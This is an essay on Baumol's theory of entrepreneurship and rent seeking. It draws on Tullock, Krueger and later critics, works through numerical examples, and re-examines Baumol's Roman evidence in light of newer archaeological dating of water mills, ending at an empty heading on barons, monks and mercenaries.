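# Baumol's theory of productive, unproductive and destructive entrepreneurship, and what it predicts for capable optimizers

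## Rents, rent seeking and the rules of the game

Baumol's theory of entrepreneurship seeks to explain why ambitious, inventive people build businesses in some societies and live off lawsuits, public office or plunder in others. Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship*, argued that every society has such people, and that the relative rewards on offer largely determine whether their work is productive, unproductive or destructive. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991), in *The Allocation of Talent*, independently reached the same basic idea and modeled it formally. Both works build on older economic research about rents and the effort people spend to get them.

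### Rents and the profits of innovators

In economics, a rent is income above the amount needed to keep a resource in its present use. In his entry on rent seeking for Econlib, an online economics library, David Henderson imagines earning $150,000 in a job he would keep for anything over $130,000. The $20,000 difference is rent. The definition does not imply that the money is ill-gotten, and Henderson notes that anyone who asks for a raise is literally seeking a rent.

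Innovators earn rents too. A firm that finds a cheaper way to make steel can go on selling at the old price and keep the difference until its rivals copy the method. This profit is a rent because it is more than the firm needs to stay in business. The economist Joseph Schumpeter saw business profit largely as a temporary reward for doing something new. But the innovator has added something, since the same steel now takes fewer resources to make, and the gain passes to buyers as rivals copy the method and prices fall. A firm with a legal monopoly gets its rent from a barrier that keeps rivals out, and the rent lasts as long as the barrier does.

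Economists therefore distinguish profit seeking from rent seeking. Tollison (2012), in *The economic theory of rent seeking*, follows James Buchanan in using "profit seeking" for competitive activity that creates new products or moves resources to more valuable uses. Rent seeking means spending effort or resources to obtain wealth by transfer instead of by creating it. Most writers who use the term have lobbying in mind, and Henderson would rather call it "privilege seeking". The broader definition also includes theft, which was part of the argument from the start.

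### What a transfer costs

In the 1950s economists began to measure the harm that monopoly does. On the standard account, a monopolist raises the price and some people stop buying, although they would have paid more than the product costs to make. The value lost from those missing sales was the whole social cost, which textbooks drew as a small triangle on a supply-and-demand diagram. The extra money that the remaining buyers paid counted as a transfer to the monopolist, with no net loss to society.

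The measured triangles were tiny. In 1954, Arnold Harberger put the American loss from monopoly at 0.07 percent of national product, and another economist later estimated it at 0.01 percent. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, recalled that such figures looked almost impossibly small given how many economists had denounced monopoly. He had responded in 1967 with *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*. Near its opening, he quoted Robert Mundell's warning that, unless someone re-examined the tools behind these studies, people would conclude that "economics has ceased to be important".

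Harvey Leibenstein had already suggested in 1966 that recorded monopoly profits are low because firms sheltered from competition grow slack and their costs rise. Tullock doubted that owners would forgo so much profit. He asked instead what it costs a firm to become sheltered. A firm that earns almost nothing under competition and would earn $100 as a monopolist will spend $99 to drive out its rivals if it has to. Proper accounts will then show a profit of $1, so a statistician looking for monopoly profits will find hardly any. The $99 was still spent on real labour and materials that gave customers nothing.

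A burglar who steals $100 in cash moves money from the victim to himself without changing society's total wealth, but the evenings he spent watching the house and the resources that went into the householder's lock are a loss to society. Hillman and Long (2017) stress in *Rent Seeking* that this loss comes before the money changes hands and includes the efforts of thieves who never succeed. Tullock (1971) applied the same reasoning to charity, bargaining, government redistribution and war in *The Cost of Transfers*. Wherever a transfer is likely, people will invest in getting it, or in stopping it if they stand to lose.

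Monopoly thus has two costs: the lost trade measured by the triangle, and the resources people use to win or resist the privilege. The second cost is easy to overstate. As Tollison points out, a bribe is itself only a transfer. Locks in a town with burglars help people produce by protecting their property, so they are waste only if the town has a feasible way to do without them.

Nor does it follow that people always spend as much as the prize is worth. Early writers mostly assumed that they do. In Richard Posner's version of 1975, which Tollison describes, ten bidders after a rent of $100,000 each spend $10,000, and the whole rent disappears in the chase. Hillman and Long set out a contest that works more like a lottery, in which a contestant's chance of winning equals that contestant's share of all the spending. If *n* equal contestants each choose their outlay to maximize expected gain,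 together they spend

(*n* − 1)/*n* × the value of the prize.

Two contestants use up half of the rent and ten use up 90 percent. Total spending is lower still when one of two rivals values the rent less than the other. Tullock came to think that people do less rent seeking than they would if contests used up the whole rent, partly because most lobbying is done in groups, whose members are tempted to leave the work to each other. Contestants who calculate sensibly therefore put no more resources, together, into contesting a rent than it is worth.

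### Krueger's import licences

Three journals rejected Tullock's paper, two of them on the grounds that it was wrong, and it came out in a new and rather obscure one. Anne Krueger published much the same theory in 1974 without citing him. Her paper, *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, gave the subject its name and applied the theory to poor countries whose governments capped imports and issued import licences, where the sums were large. People competed for these licences because a holder could buy goods at the world price and sell them at the much higher domestic one.

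How firms competed for licences depended on how officials allocated them. If officials allotted them in proportion to factory capacity, a firm could gain by building more plant even while its existing machines stood idle. If they divided licences among importers in proportion to applications, too many small importers set up in business, each handling less than it could have handled efficiently. If officials used their own judgement, firms moved to the capital, paid for trips there, or hired officials' relatives. Bribes also led people to compete for government posts by making those posts more lucrative, so more people would study for the required credentials and stay unemployed while they waited for an appointment. Krueger remarked that most of these people would not have thought of themselves as rent seekers, since getting licences was part of running a firm.

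In her model, people leave farming to chase import licences until the average income in importing, counting those who fail to get a licence, falls to the farm wage. Suppose a farm worker produces food worth 10, and licensed imports bring in 300 for work that ten people could do. Those ten people would earn 100 on farms, so the rent is 200. Newcomers enter until thirty people share the 300 and average 10 each. The extra twenty add nothing to the volume of imports, and the food they would have grown is worth 200, equal to the rent. (If farming has diminishing returns, the lost food is worth somewhat less.) A tariff that held imports to the same level would avoid this loss because it leaves no licences to chase.

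Krueger put the rents from government controls in India in 1964 at 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3 percent of national income, about seven-tenths of it from import licences. For Turkey in 1968, she estimated that import licences alone yielded rents of about 15 percent of national product. She argued that competition for rents so large was almost certain, but she did not measure what people spent competing for them. Tollison therefore reads too much into her figures when he repeats them as output wasted by rent seeking. Still, even a modest fraction of these amounts would far exceed the deadweight-loss triangles.

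### Private and social returns

The private return to an activity is what the person who undertakes it gains. Its social return is what everyone gains, minus other people's losses. Econlib's *Anne O. Krueger* recounts a case from Krueger's work on Turkey in which exporters loaded ships with stones, dumped the stones overboard and collected the government's export subsidy. The exporters earned a good private return, but society paid for the ships and crews and got nothing back.

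Private returns can also fall short of social returns. An inventor whose idea is soon copied may collect only a small part of what it is worth to everyone else. Murphy and colleagues concede that most occupations combine productive work with rent seeking. A trader in financial markets probably helps bring prices closer to what the assets are worth, yet most of the trader's income comes from less astute people on the other side of the deal. This doesn't undermine their general point that talent goes where private returns are highest, which may not be where social returns are highest.

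The private returns are set by what Baumol called the rules of the game. He meant the whole structure of rewards in an economy, not only its laws. Baumol defined entrepreneurs as people who are ingenious and creative in adding to their own wealth, power and prestige, so anything that affects those three can redirect them. A law may make an activity unprofitable, custom may attach disgrace to one that is legal and lucrative, and honours may draw people into a career that pays badly. Krueger had imagined two extremes, an economy with no restrictions, where people gain windfalls by adopting new technology or reading the market correctly, and one where regulation covers everything and they can gain them only by capturing rents. *Rent Seeking*, an entry on Libertarianism.org, concludes that whether an act counts as rent seeking depends less on the person's motive than on what the rules permit.

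### A worked example

A person has 100 units of effort to divide between production and capture. Putting *x* units into production earns 10√*x*, and putting *y* units into capture earns 5√*y*, so each further unit put into either activity earns less than the one before. Income from production equals what the person adds to society's output, while income from capture is taken from other people and adds nothing to output.

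The person maximizes total income by shifting effort until the last unit earns the same in either use. That condition is 5/√*x* = 2.5/√*y*, which gives *x* = 4*y*, so 80 units of effort go to production and 20 to capture. Output is 10√80, or about 89, and capture brings in about 22 more, for a total income of about 112.

If the rules change so that capture pays 10√*y*, say because officials start handing out valuable licences, the two activities become equally rewarding and the best split is 50 to 50. Output drops to about 71, a loss of one-fifth. The person's own income rises to about 141, half of it at the expense of others. Their aims, ability and willingness to work have not changed. If everyone were in the same position, each losing to the others as much as they took, each would end up with 71 instead of 89, and nobody could do better by being the only one to give up capture.

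How far effort shifts when payoffs change depends on how quickly returns diminish. If returns grow with the square root of effort, doubling the payoff to capture quadruples the ratio of effort spent on capture to effort spent on production, from one-quarter to one. If returns did not diminish, all 100 units would go to whichever activity paid more, and a small change in the rules could shift all of them to the other activity.

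Custom can also change the payoffs. Suppose the licences stay, but neighbours despise people who live off them, and the person minds this as much as losing half the takings. Capture is then worth 5√*y* again, and the split returns to 80 to 20 without any change in the law. But this works only if the person minds being despised, so the example now depends on an assumption about what the person cares about.

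An optimizer is anything whose behaviour shifts towards whatever brings a higher reward or score, whether it is a person, a firm or a trained AI system. Do payoffs alone determine where an optimizer directs its effort, or can two equally able optimizers facing the same payoffs divide their effort differently because their goals differ?

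## Baumol's hypothesis of constant ambition and changing rules

Baumol thought that a policymaker could largely ignore differences in people's goals. He took those goals as given and asked what ambitious people do when the rules around them change. The epigraph to his 1990 paper is a remark by the historian Eric Hobsbawm that private enterprise is biased only towards profit and has no automatic bias towards innovation.

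Economists had often blamed slowdowns in growth on a decline in the spirit of entrepreneurship. Baumol called this "a counsel of despair", since nobody knows how to revive such a spirit. Rules are easier to work with because people can observe, describe and, with luck, improve them.

### Schumpeter's list and the legal gambit

Schumpeter described innovation as carrying out new combinations, and he listed five kinds: introducing a new good or a new quality of good, adopting a new method of production, opening a new market, securing a new source of materials, and reorganizing an industry, for instance by creating or breaking up a monopoly.

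Baumol noticed that entrepreneurs do all the things on Schumpeter's list at once, so economists could ask how entrepreneurs divide their effort among them, just as they ask how investors divide capital among industries. With the list as it stood, the answer would not matter much, because society is not obviously richer or poorer if some entrepreneurs turn from better production methods to new products. Monopoly is the exception, since someone who creates one has innovated in Schumpeter's sense but may have done the public no good.

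Baumol added two items to the list. The first was technology transfer, in which an entrepreneur adapts an existing technique to a place where nobody has yet tried it. The second was innovation in rent seeking, and his argument depends on it. His example is a new legal gambit that diverts rents to whoever exploits it first. A lawyer who finds one profits from it until rivals copy it, just as a steelmaker with a cheaper process does, but the lawyer profits at someone else's expense.

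This is why Baumol's definition of entrepreneurs does not require them to contribute to society. He expected that many people who are ingenious at advancing themselves would not care much whether their work added to output, or even whether it hindered production. He credited Thorstein Veblen with having had the same idea by 1904.

### The three propositions

If the rules turn entrepreneurs away from one activity and towards another that contributes less to production, society may lose a lot. Baumol broke this reasoning into three propositions:

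1. The rules that set what each kind of enterprise pays differ dramatically between periods and between places.
2. Where the rules differ, the direction of entrepreneurs' efforts differs to match.
3. The way entrepreneurs divide their efforts between productive and unproductive activities can strongly affect how much an economy innovates and how far its discoveries spread, although other things matter too.

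Any of these claims could be true without the next. A country might change its rules while its ambitious people carry on as before, out of habit or because they lack other skills. Or they might leave trade for public office in large numbers but do little harm to innovation, because the country gets most of its technology from abroad.

Baumol drew his evidence from ancient Rome, imperial China and medieval Europe, and he did not claim equal confidence in his three propositions. He thought history confirmed quite emphatically that the rules change. He thought it strongly suggested, but did not prove, that behaviour changes with them. For the effect on innovation, he could point only to what looked like a remarkable correlation, since history offers nothing like a controlled experiment.

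There is a separate reason to expect the third proposition to hold. Douhan and Henrekson (2008), in *Entrepreneurship and Second-best Institutions*, cite a calculation by the economist William Nordhaus that entrepreneurs keep on average only about 2 percent of the surplus their activities generate. If that is roughly right, an innovation that earns its inventor $1 million brings other people about $49 million. If a lawsuit would pay the inventor just as much, a small change in relative payoffs could lead them to drop the innovation, and other people would lose that sum unless someone else soon had the same idea.

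### How constant the supply is

In setting out his central hypothesis, Baumol wrote that the rules, and not the supply of entrepreneurs or the nature of their objectives, change significantly from one period to another. Later writers, including Douhan and Henrekson, often attribute to him the view that every society has about the same amount of entrepreneurial talent. But he begins his abstract by granting that the total supply of entrepreneurs varies among societies, and he also accepted that a change in the rules can alter both the number of entrepreneurs and the kind of person who becomes one.

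These statements are not fully consistent. The weaker claim is enough for his argument, which needs only that differences in allocation outweigh differences in numbers. Suppose one society has 100 entrepreneurs, 80 of whom do productive work, and another has 120, of whom 24 do. The second has more entrepreneurs but less than a third as many productive ones. Its government would gain little by encouraging more people to become entrepreneurs under the same rules.

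Baumol also did not expect the same individuals to switch from one activity to another. If the rules begin to favour litigation over manufacturing, some manufacturers will drop out, and people with a gift for legal argument may become entrepreneurs for the first time. He compared this to a jigsaw puzzle in which circumstances determine where each piece fits, an image he took from Joan Robinson's account of how plots of land with different qualities are put to different uses. Henrekson and Sanandaji (2010), in *The interaction of entrepreneurship and institutions*, make the same point about reform in the other direction. A successful influence peddler does not automatically become an industrialist when influence peddling is no longer profitable, but leaves room for someone who can build a firm.

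Baumol called payoffs "at least one of the prime determinants" of what entrepreneurs do. He had in mind the work of economists following Jacob Schmookler, who had shown that expected payoffs heavily influence which inventions people pursue. Some of them then wrote as if hardly anything else mattered, and Baumol noted that economists now regarded this as going too far.

### Why he took goals as given

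Baumol described a Roman senator, a Chinese mandarin and a late nineteenth-century American industrialist as seekers of wealth, power and prestige. He admitted it would be ridiculous to suppose their attitudes were virtually identical, but he thought they had more in common than a casual observer would expect.

Baumol set aside differences in what entrepreneurs wanted mainly for a practical reason. He argued that even if their aims differed greatly, knowing this would be of little use to policymakers, who cannot wait centuries for aims to change and have a poor record of changing them. A legislature can change the rules much faster.

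This argument is about what governments can change, and it does not establish what causes behaviour. A farmer may put all his effort into irrigation because he cannot alter the climate, but we can't infer from his choice how much of the harvest depends on the climate. Baumol could accept that two equally able people facing the same payoffs would divide their effort differently, because he denied only that a government could make much use of that difference.

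Goals also matter because somebody has to want the rules to change. In a footnote, Baumol assumed a society whose values already favour productivity growth and asked which instruments would serve it best. He saw no basis for an economist to tell a society to hold other values, and he left the question of how rules change to historians, sociologists and anthropologists. His assumption about values is optimistic for a country where the people who write the rules live on rents.

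### Four ways to change the rules

In his own time, Baumol worried most about litigation, takeovers, and tax evasion and avoidance. He wrote that when courts can award billions of dollars, entrepreneurs will be tempted to choose lawyers rather than engineers as their closest advisers, and to sue others before others can sue them. Taxes can also divert effort. Baumol quoted the Swedish economist Assar Lindbeck, who thought that people in high-tax societies could still get rich but found it hard to do so through ordinary productive work.

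Baumol did not think these activities were always wasteful. The threat of a takeover disciplines managers who run a company badly, and some antitrust suits are justified. So a reformer has to discourage abuse of an institution while preserving its proper use. Baumol's four illustrations differ in how well they would do both.

The oldest example is the Statute of Monopolies of 1624, in which the English Parliament restricted the Crown's power to grant monopolies. With fewer royal grants to compete for, some people may have reluctantly turned to improving their land or to industry. Baumol added that the statute could have worked even if nobody switched. If more rent seekers failed while people who preferred productive work carried on, the balance would have shifted toward productive work.

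He also reported a proposal to tax capital gains by how long the investor had held the asset. The government would raise the rate sharply on assets held for short periods and cut it considerably on those held for, say, two years or more, leaving total revenue unchanged. The proposal was aimed at takeover activity that impedes production, such as "greenmail", in which an investor buys a stake in a company, threatens to take it over, and accepts a premium to sell the shares back. Someone who buys a badly managed company and spends years improving it would keep more of the gain than before. The holding period is only a rough guide to what an investor is doing, but the tax authority can observe it, unlike the investor's intentions.

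A further proposal concerned antitrust suits between firms, which a company can bring in order to hamper a competitor. American law trebles the damages in such cases, so even a doubtful claim can be worth pursuing. Baumol suggested that a firm which sues and loses should pay both sides' legal costs. To see what this would do, let *p* be the firm's chance of winning, *D* the damages, *c* its own legal costs and *k* the defendant's. Let *h* be what it is worth to the firm to have its rival tied up in court, whatever the verdict. When each side pays its own costs, the firm's expected gain from suing is

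*pD* + *h* − *c*.

When the losing plaintiff pays for both sides, the expected gain is

*pD* + *h* − *c* − (1 − *p*)*k*.

Suppose each side's costs are $2 million and the harassment is worth $3 million. A firm with no chance of winning gains $1 million by suing under the old rule and loses $1 million under the new one. A firm with a 90 percent chance pays only $200,000 more on average under the new rule. The rule deters the weakest suits but has little effect on the strongest. It also affects honest plaintiffs whose cases could go either way, especially small firms that cannot risk a large bill.

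Baumol's last example was Japan, which had far fewer lawyers and business lawsuits per person than the United States. He pointed out that a Japanese firm needed permission from the Japan Fair Trade Commission before it could sue another firm on antitrust grounds. The Commission rarely gave permission, and the firm could not appeal, so even a very litigious company would have found it hard to get into court. Baumol allowed that the explanation people often give, a cultural aversion to litigation, might still be right.

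The example shows how easily an observer can mistake the effect of a rule for national character. It cannot show how much each contributed, because Japan differed from the United States in both. The low number of lawsuits also does not prove that the rule was good. A permission requirement that stops nearly every suit will stop justified ones too, so it benefits firms that fix prices as much as firms that compete fairly.

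Baumol did not quantify what any of the four changes had done or would do. He offered them as evidence that identifiable changes in the rules exist, and that a government could make them without first reforming anyone's ambitions.

### Unproductive or destructive

Baumol introduced the phrase "unproductive entrepreneurship" for innovations in rent seeking. He discussed destruction in the case of medieval barons who took land and treasure by force, remarking that this may reduce society's wealth on net and not merely transfer it. He never said exactly where unproductive activity ends and destructive activity begins, and he often combined the two in one phrase.

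Douhan and Henrekson doubt that many activities belong in the unproductive category if it means those with no net effect on productivity. Entrepreneurial talent is scarce, they argue, so a person who uses it on a pure transfer gives up whatever it could have produced. They merge the unproductive and destructive categories into one, which they call "non-productive". Minniti, Naudé and Stam (2023), in *Is Productive Entrepreneurship Getting Scarcer?*, point out a different problem, that the effects of an activity can grow. American financial firms won looser regulation through ordinary rent seeking. On their account, this helped bring on the financial crisis of 2008–2009, which cost society far more than the firms gained.

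Whether the distinction holds depends on the baseline. Suppose a community has wealth of 1,000 and a resident could add 10 by working. If she instead wins 10 from a neighbour in court, total wealth stays at 1,000, ignoring legal costs. If she takes the 10 in a raid that ruins property worth 20, total wealth falls to 980. Relative to its starting wealth, the community loses nothing from the lawsuit and 20 from the raid. Relative to the 1,010 it would have had if she had worked, it loses 10 from the lawsuit and 30 from the raid.

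Baumol's distinction between taking wealth and destroying it therefore holds if we measure from the starting point, but becomes a difference of degree if we count forgone output. None of his three propositions depends on this choice, because in the last one he contrasts productive with unproductive activities and makes no separate claim about destructive ones.

### Compared with what?

The boundary around productive activity matters more. Douhan and Henrekson imagine a business owner who finds an ingenious way through red tape to get a production licence. The effort looks wasted because, under ideal rules, the owner would have put that ingenuity into the business itself. But the business could not have opened without it under the existing rules.

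Suppose the owner spends effort worth 30 on getting the licence, then runs a business that adds 100 to output. Without the licence, the owner would have taken a job that added 40. If no licence were required, society would get the full 100, so the loss of 30 is a reason to abolish the requirement. While the requirement exists, society still gets 70 from the business after subtracting the effort. That is 30 more than it would get from the job, which is a reason not to stop the owner from getting the licence.

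Douhan and Henrekson argue that Baumol implicitly judged activities against ideal rules and so overlooked gains of this kind. They extend the argument to corruption and organized crime. Several studies they cite found that bad institutions do less damage in countries where corruption is more common, perhaps because bribes let businesses get round obstacles. They also cite research on the Sicilian Mafia, which thrived by selling protection to new landowners after reformers broke up the feudal estates and spread landownership without creating a police force.

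Even if the corruption studies are right that bad rules hurt less where bribes are common, bribes may still be bad for the country, because officials who can sell exemptions have a reason to write more rules. A firm that pays a bribe may be doing the best it can for itself and its customers today while making it more profitable for officials to invent new regulations. Douhan and Henrekson acknowledge that the evidence is disputed, and they do not claim that getting around bad institutions always improves welfare.

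Lucas and Fuller (2017), whose title adds "Relative to what?" to Baumol's, argue that the social value of what entrepreneurs do depends on their next best alternative, and that institutions limit which alternatives they have. On this view, society is better off when entrepreneurs navigate poor institutions than when they do less. The licence example has the same structure.

Their argument also applies to activities that look respectable. An entrepreneur who sells a useful product has not necessarily created value, because the same people and materials might have produced something better. Suppose a subsidized start-up makes software worth 8 and employs engineers who would otherwise have made something worth 10. Society is poorer by 2, even though the firm's customers are satisfied. A list that sorted occupations into productive and unproductive would wrongly count this firm as productive.

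### Evading and altering the rules

Baumol mostly described entrepreneurs who respond to the rules as they find them. Henrekson and Sanandaji add people who evade the rules and people who set out to alter them. They keep his division by social value, with the unproductive and destructive categories merged, and cross it with these three responses. Their examples include the following:

| | Abide by the rules | Evade the rules | Alter the rules |
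|---|---|---|---|
| **Productive** | Pursue an ordinary business opportunity | Get round stifling labour regulations with a new kind of contract | Provide a new local public good |
| **Unproductive or destructive** | Sue competitors for a share of their profits | Bribe an official to obtain a contract | Lobby for a regulation that protects an industry |

Both rows have an entry in every column, so we cannot judge whether a person's work is productive by whether they obey the rules. Henrekson and Sanandaji say they do not disagree with Baumol here, because they are adding kinds of activity he had not considered.

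Elert and Henrekson (2016) define evasive entrepreneurship as profit-driven business activity that uses innovations to get around existing institutions by exploiting contradictions in them. Their examples range from a secret agreement among Chinese farmers in the 1970s to the ride-hailing companies of the 2010s. They hold that evasion can be productive, unproductive or destructive. It can keep old rules from stifling development when the economy is changing fast, and it can push governments to reform. Minniti and colleagues describe research on Chinese entrepreneurs who lobbied for market reforms, or broke the law, and eventually persuaded the authorities to permit what they were already doing.

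Whether evading a rule helps or harms society depends on what the rule does. A ride-hailing company might ignore both a cap on the number of taxis and a requirement to insure passengers. Ignoring the cap brings more cars and lower fares, but ignoring the insurance requirement leaves injured passengers to pay their own costs. The company profits in both cases, so its profits do not show which rule was worth keeping.

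People can also sell changes in how a rule works in practice. Douhan and Henrekson describe tax consultants who find lawful ways for clients to avoid a tax, and litigants who discover that a little-used law could hurt a company and accept payment not to use it. Officials do something similar when they threaten to withdraw a licence and take money to let the holder keep it. All of these people leave the wording of the law unchanged but alter its effects, which are what businesses respond to.

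If talented people keep altering the effects of the rules, they partly determine the payoffs themselves. This is a problem for a theory in which rules determine payoffs and payoffs direct talent. Baumol did not explicitly address this feedback. At the least, anyone testing his second proposition has to find out how the rules operate in practice rather than rely on the statutes.

### The best case for the typology

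The objections are strongest against using the categories to classify activities before investigating their effects, which Baumol did not do. Douhan and Henrekson grant that the typology was never meant for this, and that Baumol's purpose was to evaluate systems of rules. For that purpose, it is right to compare the rules with better ones. The licence seeker in their example behaves sensibly, but a system of rules is seriously defective if sensible people must spend so much of their ability on permits.

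The theory depends only on a gap between an activity's private and social returns, measured against a stated alternative, so it does not require a fixed list of good and bad occupations. "Productive", "unproductive" and "destructive" are shorthand for the size and direction of that gap. An activity's label may change with circumstances, as it does for lawsuits when courts begin to award triple damages, without affecting the argument.

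Minniti and colleagues note that measures of entrepreneurship are often only weakly related to economic growth, and that government programmes to promote entrepreneurship have seldom worked well. Both findings are less puzzling if, as Baumol argued, what entrepreneurs do matters more than how many there are. Researchers have also applied his typology to wars that continue even though they ruin the countries involved, since some of the people who could end the fighting may be making a living from it.

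The critics are still right that a government may make bad rules more harmful if it bans whatever looks unproductive but leaves in place the rules that gave rise to it. Baumol's proposals avoid this mistake because each changes the payoff to an activity at its source. But his standard of comparison is easier to apply to ancient Rome than to two present-day countries. Douhan and Henrekson observe that modern Western institutions can pass for ideal when compared with those of the Roman Empire.

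### Whether prestige makes the theory unfalsifiable

Suppose that commerce pays 100, public office pays 60, and the ablest people choose office. A defender of Baumol can explain this by saying that office carries extra prestige worth at least 40. If they had chosen commerce, the same defender would have said that the prestige was worth less than 40. If the only evidence about prestige is the career people chose, the theory fits any choice and so can't explain why people made the one they did.

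Two features of the theory make the hypothesis even harder to test. Someone who cares nothing for wealth, power or prestige is not an entrepreneur by Baumol's definition, so they cannot be a counterexample. Baumol also allowed that a change in the rules may bring in new people while others drop out, so an individual who ignores the change is not a counterexample either.

Baumol anticipated the charge of tautology. He answered that his discussion was "no tissue of tautologies" because one can test whether a particular change in the rules redirects entrepreneurs without any major change in their goals. He added that he had searched the literature on entrepreneurs extensively and found no earlier discussion of how they divide themselves among activities, which suggested to him that the idea was not self-evident. Boettke and Piano (2016), in *Baumol's productive and unproductive entrepreneurship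 after 25 years*, are similarly surprised that nobody had put such a basic point that way before. But the idea's novelty doesn't show that it isn't a tautology, since people can overlook tautologies too.

The reply about testing is much stronger. Let *w* stand for what an activity pays in money and *s* for the prestige it brings, valued in the same units. A person chooses commerce over office when

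*w*(commerce) + *s*(commerce) > *w*(office) + *s*(office).

Nobody can observe *s* directly, but the hypothesis can still be tested. Suppose a reform raises the pay of commerce from 100 to 120 and changes nothing else. Everyone who preferred commerce still does, and some who preferred office may switch, so the number choosing commerce may rise or stay the same but cannot fall. If entrepreneurs moved towards office instead, the hypothesis would be wrong. The test requires good grounds for thinking that prestige did not shift at the same time, but nobody has to measure it.

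A defender could still insist that it had shifted, and that the prestige of office must have risen by more than 20 in the year of the reform. To rule this out, an investigator needs evidence of prestige that does not come from career choices, and could get it by asking people to rank occupations before the reform takes effect. For the distant past, a historian could look at whom the law barred from office, or which professions respectable families accepted in a son-in-law.

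Passing such a test would show only that litigants respond to costs, for example by bringing fewer weak lawsuits when a rule makes them more expensive. Most economists would have expected that, and it would not establish that rules account for most of the difference between more and less litigious societies.

Baumol's reply is therefore a stronger defence of his policy proposals than of his second proposition, which compares whole economies. Two societies centuries apart will differ in their laws, in what they admire and perhaps in what their people want, and any of these differences might explain why their talented people chose different careers. Boettke and Piano nevertheless consider historical comparison suitable for studying the fundamental causes of growth, and regret that so few researchers took it up after him. Baumol wrote that a hypothesis gains tentative support when it helps to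 explain something that would be hard to account for if the hypothesis were false, a standard that suits this kind of evidence. His historical cases meet that standard only where the sources show what a society rewarded and admired, independently of what its ambitious people went on to do.

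## Baumol's historical cases and later scholarship

The rules of an economy usually change slowly, so Baumol looked for evidence across many centuries and several civilizations. He took all his facts from historians' work, warned that many of the views he reported were in dispute, and wrote that none of the evidence could be considered conclusive.

In each case, Baumol described what a society rewarded, what its ambitious people did, and how far useful techniques spread. Historians can be right about the rewards but wrong about how far techniques spread, and since 1990 they have mainly revised their views on the spread of techniques.

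### Rome's honours and its water mills

A Roman of good family could respectably grow rich from land, lending at interest and public office. Cicero governed the province of Cilicia in 51 and 50 BC, by all accounts honestly, and finished his term with 2.2 million sesterces in legitimate profits. He once described 600,000 sesterces a year as enough for a life of luxury. People could also grow rich from trade and industry, but they lost standing by doing so. Freedmen, former slaves who bore a social stigma for life, did much of this work. Those who prospered hoped to retire to the country and live from land and loans, as the upper classes did.

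As a result, Baumol argued, Romans neglected techniques they already had. Engineers in Alexandria knew almost every form of gearing in use today and had a working steam engine, which opened and closed the doors of a temple. The water mill mattered more, because it was the first major source of power on land other than people and animals. According to Moses Finley, the historian of the ancient world from whom Baumol took his dates, the mill existed by the first century BC, but there is little evidence of its use before the third century AD, and it came into general use only in the fifth and sixth.

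Some historians had blamed this delay on the abundance of slaves. Baumol answered that slaves cost money to keep, and that an owner who made them turn a millstone when a stream could have done it wasted labour that would have earned more elsewhere. Baumol conceded that slavery might explain a good deal if Roman landowners were poor managers, as Finley thought.

Baumol relied on Finley for Cicero's profits, the history of the mill and much of his account of Roman attitudes. Finley believed that cheap labour and an elite with little interest in maximizing returns had held technology back. The attitudes and the stagnation fit together when both are taken from Finley, but they are then parts of one historian's interpretation, not two independent observations.

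### Rome after Finley

Greene (2000), in *Technological innovation and economic progress in the ancient world*, complained that scholars had long treated ancient stagnation as a fact when it was an interpretation. He thought a 1965 article by Finley had gained disproportionate influence because it reached so many readers outside classics and archaeology. Baumol was one of those readers. Greene reexamined the texts alongside archaeological finds and concluded that ancient technology was much more dynamic than scholars had assumed.

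Wilson (2002), in *Machines, Power and the Ancient Economy*, studied water-lifting devices, grain mills, and the use of water power in mining. He argued that water power was in wide and varied use by the first century AD, at least two centuries earlier than Finley had thought, and that machines had an important effect on the economy's performance.

The two dates differ because they come from different kinds of evidence. Earlier historians had mostly counted mentions of mills in texts. In 1984 Örjan Wikander pointed out that epic poems and tragedies rarely have a reason to mention a water mill, while law codes, saints' lives and monastic charters often do. Writers took up these last three genres in the fourth and fifth centuries, so mentions would have multiplied even if nobody had built another mill. Wilson reports in *The uptake of mechanical technology in the ancient world* that the number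 of excavated sites tripled in the 22 years after Wikander wrote. The sites are most numerous in the second and third centuries, and no surviving literary text from that period mentions a water mill.

The sample is still small. The historian Walter Scheidel called it "feeble", and Wilson (2014), in *Quantifying Roman Economic Performance by Means of Proxies*, found the word understandable. Excavators might also notice Roman stone more readily than early medieval timber, but Wilson replies that many Roman mills in northern Europe were wooden too, and that archaeologists can identify a mill from its millstones alone. Rivers that shift their course destroy older sites more often than recent ones, which should make Roman mills harder to find than medieval ones. Not everyone has accepted the new dates. Munro (2002), in *Industrial Energy from Water-Mills in the European Economy, Fifth to Eighteenth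 Centuries*, still placed the first widespread use of watermills in the fourth or fifth century.

Wilson compares Roman times with the fifth to ninth centuries, whereas Baumol compared Rome with Europe in the eleventh to thirteenth centuries. The Romans may have built more mills than their immediate successors but far fewer than people did in the High Middle Ages. Baumol's contrast may therefore still hold as a difference of degree, but Rome no longer looks like a society that left a great invention almost unused.

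Technologies other than mills also spread. Flohr (2016), in *Innovation and Society in the Roman World*, describes how glass-blowing, which Syrian or Judean craftsmen probably discovered in the early first century BC, spread throughout the empire within about 150 years. By the late first century AD, households of every class in Pompeii owned glass. Concrete, arches and standard building materials made construction cheaper and reduced the skill needed to build a wall. Scheidel has objected that the Romans mostly absorbed and spread techniques from the Greek-speaking East, and that this could not sustain growth in output per person. He may be right about growth. But Baumol claimed that the allocation of talent affects how far discoveries spread as well as how many people make, and Scheidel himself says the Romans spread them.

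Flohr also reinterprets two stories that Finley had used. In the first, which Baumol repeats, a man shows the emperor Tiberius unbreakable glass, and Tiberius has him beheaded for fear that gold would lose its value. In the second, the emperor Vespasian rewards an engineer for an inexpensive way to haul columns up a hill but declines to use it, because he wants to keep labourers in work. Flohr points out that both inventors expected a reward, and that Tiberius acted as he did because he understood how valuable the glass might be. If the stories reflect real conditions, Romans cared about inventions, but an inventor's return could depend on one man's mood. That defect in the rules is closer to Baumol's theory than to the indifference that Finley saw.

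Wealthy Romans were also less averse to business than Baumol's account suggests, at least when they could do it on their own land. Flohr mentions nobles who built saltwater fishponds as commercial investments. After Licinius Lucullus died, the contents of his ponds reportedly sold for four million sesterces, nearly twice what Cicero made in Cilicia. Several of the mills Wilson cites stood on country villas in what are now France, Germany and England. Landowners could apparently install machinery without disgrace, and freedmen could take up the trades their social superiors avoided. The Roman rules may have affected who did productive work more than how much of it got done.

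### Barons, monks and mercenaries

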